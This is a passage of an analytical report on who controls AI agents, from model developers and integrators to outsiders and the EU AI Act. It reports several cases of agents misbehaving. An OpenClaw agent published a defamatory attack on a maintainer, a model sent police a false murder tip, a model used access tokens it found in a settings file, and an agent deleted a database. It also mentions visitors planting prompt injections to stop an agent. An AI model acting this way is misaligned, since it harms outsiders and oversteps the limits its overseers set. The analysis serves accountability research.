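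Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing special about Fable 5. It said that many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but these claims are specific enough for others to test.

Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but objects on legal grounds. Commerce had advised in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power. A licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose,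 had no precedent.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and that its motive for singling out Anthropic was unclear. Some observers suspected that the government had targeted the company because of an earlier dispute with the Department of War. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

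The secrecy is the most serious of these problems because outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified withdrawing this model, and other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar letter. A government may still need to stop a dangerous model quickly, and Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments.

Commerce also had control, two steps away from any agent. It could restrict Anthropic, and Anthropic could restrict access to the model, which stopped work in products that Commerce had probably never examined. The order was about foreign nationals, but Anthropic's only usable way to restrict access applied to everyone.

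The order also affected how Fable 5 behaved after its return. Anthropic worked with the government on a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The order can therefore change which model answers a programmer fixing an ordinary bug.

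In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to 9to5Mac. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

### Thirty agents and three families of models

A change to one model matters more if many products use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all of the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only the companies behind those families and some Chinese developers ran their own models.

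Leon Staufer, who led the work, warned that a price change, an outage or a decline in one model's safety "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents" (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*). In a small outage on 30 July 2026, a fault at the model provider disrupted Fable 5 in Copilot (GitHub, *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors*, 2026). But concentration also helps safety researchers, who can learn about many products by studying a few models.

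Tests of a model alone can't show how an agent built on it will behave, so Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including its guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 24 of 40 (60%) |
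| Enterprise | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself. A blank entry means only that the researchers found no public record of testing; the company may still have done some. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

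HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the models and HubSpot the surrounding software, while the customer decides what the agent does and whether its actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that in chains like this "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

That description fairly reflects what the companies disclose, but the researchers did not test the agents. Control can also be uneven even when responsibility is unclear. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so a bad update at OpenAI could affect every Breeze customer's agents at once, whereas one customer's careless template would affect only that customer.

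### Fixed versions, other suppliers and open weights

An integrator can protect itself from unannounced changes by requesting a particular version of a model, and can then test a new version before moving to it. For example, companies that build on Anthropic's current model request it as "claude-fable-5-2", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Customers can use a fixed version only as long as a supplier offers it. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop six models on 1 September, including Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, which gave customers a month to adapt. A fixed version also doesn't protect against an order like the one in June, and it may not keep everything that affects the answers the same. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July, but the new classifier blocked requests that the old safeguards had allowed. Staying with an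 old version also means keeping its flaws, so anyone who had stayed with ChatGPT's model of 26 April 2025 would have kept the flattery.

Switching to another model helps when a supplier fails. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index explicitly let users choose among models from different companies. Copilot's users could move to another Claude model the day Fable 5 became unavailable. But the replacement may need different instructions and new tests, and it may make different mistakes with the same permissions. Switching also helps little when nobody has noticed that a model changed.

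A developer can also refuse to supply an integrator. In August 2026, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, the maker of the coding tool PocketOS had used, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts. IDC (2026) observes that the withdrawal strengthens Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent. IDC adds that programmers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models with their own access keys, but Cursor itself would have no contractual right to future models.

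*Open-weight models* give integrators more independence. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so an integrator can run a copy on its own machines. The developer cannot update that copy or switch it off, and a government that wanted to withdraw the model would have to act against everyone who holds a copy. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, argued that the ban on Fable 5 could push companies outside the United States towards capable open models and make China more influential.

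The integrator then has to pay for the computers, build safeguards and watch for misuse, as the developer used to. If the model turns out to flatter people, no company can roll it back for everyone. Seven agents in the Index have open-source frameworks or harnesses, but an integrator that runs one with Claude or GPT still depends on Anthropic or OpenAI.

For a small company like Legion, the most practical protection is probably to use a fixed model version and have a tested replacement from another supplier. This would not have given Legion access to Fable 5 in June, but its developers could have kept working.

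### Is the developer the real controller?

A developer can change or stop every agent that uses its hosted model, so one could argue that the developer is the real controller and everyone else only fills in details. The four layers of control show where this is right. The table describes a model developer that did not also build the product.

| Layer | What the developer determines for all runs | What it usually doesn't know about one run |
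|---|---|---|
| Tracking | How well the model reads, writes and uses tools | Whether it has the right file or figure |
| Regulating | The model's habits in carrying out a plan, and which steps the safeguards block | The integrator's rules and the user's permissions |
| Monitoring | How readily the model doubts its plan and asks for help | Whether the plan still fits the user's situation |
| Targeting | Which goals the model refuses | What the user wants, and why |

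The developer has the most influence over behaviour that recurs from run to run. If a model flatters people in thousands of unrelated conversations, the likely cause is its training, which only the developer can correct. An integrator's instructions can reduce the flattery in one product.

Between versions, the developer runs a slower control loop. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a more intuitive and effective personality, so it trained the model towards that goal, measured the results and adjusted. OpenAI controlled every part of this loop, but in April 2025 it still lost control for several days because its measurements rewarded the wrong thing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department intervened in Anthropic's loop by making stronger safeguards a condition of release.

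Within a single run, the developer's power is much cruder, because switching a model off for everyone cannot direct or correct a particular task. Anthropic could have saved the PocketOS database by switching off Opus 4.6 for everyone that Friday afternoon, but it had no way to know that a customer's agent was about to delete something. The shutdown would also have stopped all the runs that were going well.

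The power to stop an agent does not by itself show who controls it, because that test always favours the party with the broadest power to stop it, however little that party can see. By that test, the real controller in June was the Commerce Department, which knew even less than Anthropic about what Legion's lawyers were drafting.

Developers can see more if they keep more data. Anthropic required customers to let it hold Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that it could detect misuse, whereas Copilot's other Claude models ran without such retention. The records would contain an agent's prompts and answers, but not necessarily what happened afterwards on a customer's machine. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, barred its own employees from using Fable 5 in Copilot over data retention, according to a headline from The Verge carried by Newsquawk (2026).

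Anthropic has since offered a compromise. Eligible companies can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without data retention until the end of 2026, as GitHub (2026) explained in September. After that, they must accept automated safety monitoring but may be able to encrypt the stored data with their own keys.

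## A software maintainer and a police tip line: people outside the deployment

Legion LegalTech had a contract with Anthropic and knew which government department had cut off its model. Agents also affect *outsiders*, people who did not choose the agent, build it or supply anything it runs on. Outsiders often learn about an agent only after it has acted, if at all.

In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had refused its code. An anonymous individual ran the agent, using models from several companies. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was the developer, integrator and user in that case.

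### The code that Scott Shambaugh refused

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions to projects like his, which strained the volunteers who review them. Matplotlib therefore required a person to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it.

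A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun then proposed a small speed improvement, in response to a request the project had labelled "Good first issue". The code was clearly AI-generated, according to Willison (2026), and the account's profile displayed the crab and shrimp emoji that users of the agent program OpenClaw favour. Shambaugh closed the proposal, a step he considered routine. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

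The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, defamatory. He wrote about what happened in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. With help from a reader, he reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch and an apology before the stretch ended, but the attack stayed online.

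Shambaugh could see what the agent was doing but not who ran it. He publicly asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove ownership, someone would have to send him a key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

### How OpenClaw makes the user an integrator

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own or a rented computer. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes it as a collection of system prompts, a connector to the user's email, calendar and messaging services, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. The prompts are in seven text files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, one file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

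An OpenClaw user is also the integrator, because the user writes the standing instructions and decides what the agent can connect to. OpenClaw's developers keep some influence because they supply the default files, including a SOUL.md that contains an invitation for the agent to edit it.

The United Nations University (UNU) credits OpenClaw with letting anyone who can type a WhatsApp message use an agent without writing code. Many people have probably taken on an integrator's job without thinking of it as one.

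### What the operator had set up

The person operating MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Their statement appears in Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduced in full. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to set itself reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. They also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

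The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not reach the operator's personal data. No single company saw everything the agent did, because the operator switched between models from several companies. These arrangements protected the operator from the agent and the model developers, but did not protect the maintainers whose projects the agent wrote to.

SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. Its one firm rule prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh saw none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The file also instructed the agent to keep revising it and to tell the user about any change. The operator had full authority over the file, but said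 they did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared.

The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies" with minimal supervision, but didn't say how many times a day they checked on the agent. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to reply without consulting them. After it reported the angry reaction to its attack, they told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why.

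The operator's account is weak evidence because the operator is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their involvement, and nobody has published the agent's complete logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's judgements, but he gives reasons for them. The agent produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and it apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to arrange. The activity record fits an agent working unattended, but the operator could still have sent a single message telling it to retaliate.

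The operator could have stopped the agent at any point or taken the post down. GitHub could have suspended the account that the agent used for its code, comments and blog, but someone would have had to alert GitHub first. Each model developer could have refused to serve the agent but saw only part of its work. Shambaugh could close the proposal and publish a reply. He had the expertise to recognise an agent and spent hours that day drafting his answer, which many people in his position could not have done.

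### Do self-run agents return control to users?

There is a good argument that self-run agents return to users much of the control that commercial products give to integrators. A shop cannot write the standing instructions of a customer's own agent. The employee with the travel claim had no setting for filing hotel bills below the cap and asking about the others, but someone running an open-source harness could add that rule. The agent's memory stays on a machine the user controls, and the user can switch models when a developer changes or withdraws one.

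MJ Rathbun's operator had all these advantages. They set the goal, chose the models, and could rewrite the prompts or switch the agent off. A rule in the harness that held back any post about a named person until the operator had read it would probably have prevented the attack. Instead, the operator made the agent ask them things less often. Holding more of the layers gave the operator more ways to control the agent, but it didn't make them watch it more closely. It also made them responsible for checks that an integrator's staff might otherwise have designed.

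One incident cannot show how self-run agents usually turn out. The woman who built the healthcare platform had also taken over much of the integrator's job, and she let nothing reach the live system without her approval. But her own practice depended on the result, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator was using other people's projects for what they called a social experiment.

That difference shows a limit of the argument for self-run agents, which is about the balance between users and companies. The argument may be right about that balance without protecting anyone else. Some of an integrator's restrictions serve the integrator and others protect strangers, and a user who runs their own agent avoids both.

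### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, the model was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. It filled in and submitted the tip form.

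Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and the model's instructions. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms.

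Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible given the task. But the form contained only a first-person account of a sighting, with nothing about the task that explained it. Railway's API had similarly received a token and an ID, with no indication that the agent mistakenly believed it was working in staging.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Persistence explains the property map incident better than the tip, because Haiku had no restriction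 to work around. The people who wrote its instructions had listed the harms they could foresee, but the list did not include a false witness statement.

A better list would not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected a further confirmation page.

### Eighty-one days

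Anthropic had a record of the tip from the night the model sent it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk ones, such as those involving random web pages, until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and police say the company shut the test down that day.

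The police learned of the tip nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Putting the riskiest tests first was sensible, since nobody can read every transcript at once. The nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic needed time to work out why the model had done it, but the police only needed to know that a certain message on a certain date was false. Anthropic was sure enough of that on 28 September to stop the test.

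The tip did little damage because the police department's spam filter caught the notification email and no detective saw it. Anthropic describes the impact of the incidents it has identified as minimal, which seems accurate here, but if the filter had missed the email, an officer might have looked for a suspect who did not exist or contacted a grieving family about a new witness.

Novaknown also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. None went any further. Nineteen date from August, when the Philadelphia tip was already in Anthropic's records. If someone had noticed the tip in July, Anthropic might have checked how agents in its other tests were using forms.

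Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It has also built a tool that blocked all the described cases when the company tested it on them. This is weak evidence that the tool will prevent future incidents, because a tool designed around known incidents may still miss new kinds.

### The same seam in both cases

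| | MJ Rathbun | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| User and integrator | An anonymous individual | Anthropic |
| Model developer | Several companies | Anthropic |
| Where the operator could see the action | The agent's blog and messages | The test transcripts |
| When the operator stepped in | After the public reaction, with a mild rebuke | After 72 days, by ending the test |
| Did the outsider know about it? | Yes, from the agent's reply | No, for 81 days |
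| Could the outsider reach the operator? | No | Yes, but had no reason to try |

Shambaugh knew what had happened but could not find anyone to complain to. The police could have reached Anthropic by phone, but nothing in the unsigned message connected it with an AI company.

In Seifert and Hutchins's terms, both operators lacked attention. They had access to the text, and either would surely have recognised the problem on reading it. At PocketOS, Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes because his own service stopped working. A false accusation or a false tip doesn't disrupt anything for the person who runs the agent, so an operator has to look for harm to outsiders in order to notice it.

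Because Anthropic held all the roles, once it had found the tip it could end the test and restrict every internal evaluation without asking another company, much as Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers. In the first case, the roles were scattered, which made it difficult even to find a responsible person. The outsider had no control in either case while the agent was running.

In Hollnagel and Woods's terms, outsiders belong to an agent's environment. But they have their own processes to control, such as a software project or a murder investigation, and to them the agent is a disturbance. The police were technically a platform, because the agent acted on their website, but they had published a form for witnesses and had no reason to think they were part of an AI test.

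### Agents that identify themselves

Shambaugh wants rules on identifying AI agents, on operators' liability and on tracing who owns an agent, and wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. A person who receives a message may need to know both that an agent sent it and whose agent it was.

If the tip had included a line saying that it came from an automated Anthropic test and giving an address for complaints, a police officer could have discarded it and written to the company. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent, so a label saying "AI" would have added little unless it also named the agent's owner.

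Labels work only if operators are willing to use them. A website could try to catch unlabelled agents by making every visitor prove that they are human. But the Philadelphia tip form accepts messages without a name, presumably because some witnesses are afraid to give one. If the police demanded identification to keep agents out, they might lose those witnesses. It is fairer to make the people who run agents responsible for labelling them, and to accept that some unlabelled agents will get through. Operators of useful agents also have a reason to object to labels, because a website that can recognise agents can exclude them all, as Amazon has tried to do.

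### An operator someone can reach

Shambaugh got a better response to a second grievance that month. A senior reporter at Ars Technica used AI while writing about the attack and published quotations that Shambaugh had never given. Readers knew which publication and reporter to hold to account. Ars Technica issued a statement, and the reporter apologised. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator, who was anonymous and had no reputation to lose.

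Publishing operators' names would create that pressure, but it would also reduce their privacy. People have legitimate reasons to write software or express opinions anonymously, and a beginner whose agent misbehaves once could face many angry strangers. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt.

A platform could instead keep a working contact for whoever runs an agent's account, forward complaints, and disclose the name only when a court requires it. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator on the first day without learning who they were. The platform would have to check the contacts and protect the list from theft, which GitHub can afford more easily than a small forum can. People who run open models on their own computers could avoid any register kept by model developers, but they would still need accounts on other people's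 services to reach many people. It is therefore probably better to place the requirement on platforms.

### Reporting and stopping an agent

With no official way to stop MJ Rathbun, some people tried their own methods. A commenter on The Shamblog reported that visitors had filled the agent's pages with prompt injections and a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue. The string could work only if the agent was using a Claude model. The commenter thought the string had also caused the refusals Shambaugh got when he asked chatbots to research the affair.

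An agent that obeyed a stop order from any stranger would be easy to sabotage, so reports need to go to someone with the authority to judge them. A platform could suspend an agent's ability to post about a person who complains until the operator replies. If the complaint were false, the operator would lose only a little time. But companies could file complaints to silence accurate criticism, and someone would have to read each one. Volunteer projects would struggle to do this because agents already send them more code than they can comfortably review. A suspended account should also remain available as evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that there would be a public record.

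A complaints channel does not help people who do not know that an agent has affected them. They depend on the operator to check its records and tell them. Reading every transcript by hand would be expensive, but software could pick out each form that an agent submits to a real website and send it to a person within a day or two. An operator could also commit to a deadline for telling anyone who received a false message, and give the full explanation later.

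Outsiders would still rely on the operator to check itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for credible third-party verification. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) adds in its headline that the White House has required AI companies to report security incidents. Whether such a requirement would help people like the Philadelphia police depends on what counts as a security incident. The department found no sign that anyone had breached its systems, because the model had used a public form in the ordinary way.

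## The EU AI Act: how a law divides duties among the parties

The Philadelphia police had to rely on Anthropic to check its own records and tell them what it found. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, replaces some of this voluntary cooperation with legal duties. It divides those duties among several parties, so one can read it as a set of assumptions about what each party can control. For example, requiring a company to suspend a system it uses when that system becomes dangerous makes sense only if the company can notice the danger and stop the system.

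### Roles in the Act

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity" (quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*). The Act has separate rules for providers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products.

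| Party | Usual role under the Act | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | It is also a system provider if it sells its own assistant |
| Integrator | Provider of an AI system | A firm that builds an assistant for its own staff is both provider and deployer |
| User | Deployer | A private user has no deployer duties |
| Platform | None, if the agent merely calls or visits it | It may owe help under a contract if it supplies a service to the integrator |

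The exception for private users makes more sense for someone planning a holiday than for MJ Rathbun's operator, who let an agent act freely in other people's software projects as a social experiment. That operator might count as a provider for assembling the agent, but *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the definition leaves some doubt about how involved someone must be to count as one when others do the development.

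The gap for platforms matters more. Companies that supply an agent's tools are providers of neither models nor systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this gap perhaps the hardest part of the problem of many hands, in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties. Railway had the easiest reliable way to save PocketOS's database, yet a company in its position would have no role under the Act.

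Most of the demanding duties also apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for eight sensitive areas, including education, justice and employment. Because the classification depends on intended use, a coding or shopping agent will usually not count as high-risk, however much it can delete or spend. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can change after the sale. They cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI, although it dates from 2023, before lawmakers had settled the final text.

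Draft guidelines from May 2026 would make it harder for sellers of general-purpose assistants to avoid the high-risk category. A seller would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if its other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

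| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, including Articles 14, 25 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The provisions that matter most for dividing control over a hiring assistant are law but do not yet bind anyone. Even after December 2027, a type of system already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear how long this exemption would cover an assistant whose model changes every few months.

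The Act has no separate rules for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its thinking "only preliminary". The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 mention agents, according to its press release (European Commission, 2026). But the transparency rules would not have helped Scott Shambaugh find out whose agent had attacked him.

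### Four articles about seams

Article 53 requires a model developer to give integrators enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). At a minimum, the documentation must include a general description of the model and information such as its input formats and training data (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XII*). The developer's evaluation results go in a separate file, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). An integrator therefore has a weaker claim to those results than the regulator does, although the integrator has to build the safeguards.

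Article 25 determines when one company takes over another's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an integrator or user becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies one.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

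Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the product and may leave others for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements largely overlap with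 Passi and Singh's four conditions for overseeing an agent.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Two duties are limited by what the deployer controls. Deployers must ensure that input data is relevant and representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and they must keep the system's logs only if the logs are under their control.

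Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design for oversight but deployers need not put the design into practice. This reading seems slightly too strict. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if implementation is optional. But the duty requires only what the instructions require, and a provider that wants to sell its product has a reason to keep them undemanding.

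Their criticism of the stop button is harder to answer. Someone has to specify the triggers for an automatic shutdown in advance, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. Neither can retract forty rejections that an agent has already emailed.

### A hiring assistant

Suppose a software company uses another company's model to add a hiring assistant to its personnel software. A retail chain in the EU connects the assistant to a recruitment site, where it reads applicants' profiles, ranks them, and drafts invitations and rejections for a recruiter to approve. The rules for employment are among those whose start date moved, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so from December 2027 the parties would have roughly the following duties.

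| Party | Main duties | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, and agree in writing what help it will give | Knowledge of the applicants, the jobs and the site |
| Software company (provider) | Assess and register the system, test its accuracy, build in oversight, write instructions | Insight into why the model ranks people as it does |
| Retail chain (deployer) | Assign competent overseers, monitor, keep logs, tell applicants about the assistant | Access to the model or the ranking method |
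| Recruitment site | None as a site that the assistant merely visits | Any sign that an assistant is reading its pages |

One day the site changes its profile format, and a parental leave that used to appear as "career break" now appears as an empty field. The assistant treats the empty field as missing experience and ranks those applicants lower. The retail chain must suspend the system if it has reason to think there is a risk, but the recruiter sees a plausible list of well-qualified people, with no sign of a problem. The software company tested the assistant on the old format, and the model developer has never seen either format. The site's operator knows about the change but not about its effect. Every party may have met its duties, but there is still a control gap.

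A written agreement could close this gap by requiring the site to announce changes of format. But Article 25 requires an agreement only if the site supplies a service for the assistant. If the software company pays for a data connection, the site probably does supply one. If the assistant opens the site in a browser under the recruiter's account, as Comet did at Amazon, the site's operator may not know that the site has become part of a hiring system. Whether an agreement is required then depends on how the assistant connects to the site, which makes no difference to the applicants.

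The same division applies to the regulators. Under the amended Act, the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the system when they come from the same corporate group. Here they come from different companies, so the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant. Anyone investigating the rankings would need information from both.

A smaller firm could be worse off. Suppose a bakery has a general office assistant whose seller has properly ruled out high-risk uses, and the owner asks it to rank forty job applicants. The bakery may have changed the assistant's purpose under Article 25 and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, for a product it can't inspect. The seller wouldn't have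 to help, because it had excluded such uses. That exclusion is reasonable, since the seller never tested the assistant for hiring, and the bakery could comply by ranking the applicants itself. But if the bakery uses the assistant anyway, the Act assigns the duties to the party least able to fulfil them. According to a document from the Council of the EU, the Commission has been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which could usefully settle this case.

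### The recruiter as a crumple zone

If a newspaper reported the biased rankings, the retail chain could point out that a recruiter had approved every rejection. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. Like the part of a car that deforms to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, who thought a light on the control panel meant that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the valve a command to close.

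The recruiter has four hours for 400 applicants, or 36 seconds each. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe a similar arrangement in which one therapist stands by to take over from many chatbots whenever a warning appears. They argue that the therapist is responsible for failures but has no real power to prevent them.

The Act gives the recruiter some protection by placing its duties on the companies, with the heaviest on the provider. If the chain assigned the job to someone without the competence, authority or support to do it, the chain would be in breach. An employer that allowed 36 seconds per applicant would have difficulty arguing that it had provided support. But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum workload, and when a system has a stop button, people can easily ask afterwards why nobody pressed it. The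 Act also does not prevent an employer from disciplining the recruiter.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent still applies.

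### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a more demanding test of whether people control a system that acts without anyone directing each step. The test has two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

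Each condition can be met without anyone operating the system directly. A system could satisfy tracking with nobody watching, if it reliably changed its behaviour when the relevant reasons changed. The hiring assistant fails tracking because the chain wants people who can do the job, and an applicant's parental leave has no bearing on that. It would fail just as badly if a recruiter approved each ranking, unless the recruiter could detect the error.

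The Act addresses tracking indirectly, mainly by requiring high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues find these measures better suited to tasks with a known right answer, such as recognising an image. Their example of a harder task is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is clearly correct. Ranking job applicants poses a similar problem. An accuracy score can measure how often the assistant agrees with past recruiters, but those recruiters may have marked people down for taking leave.

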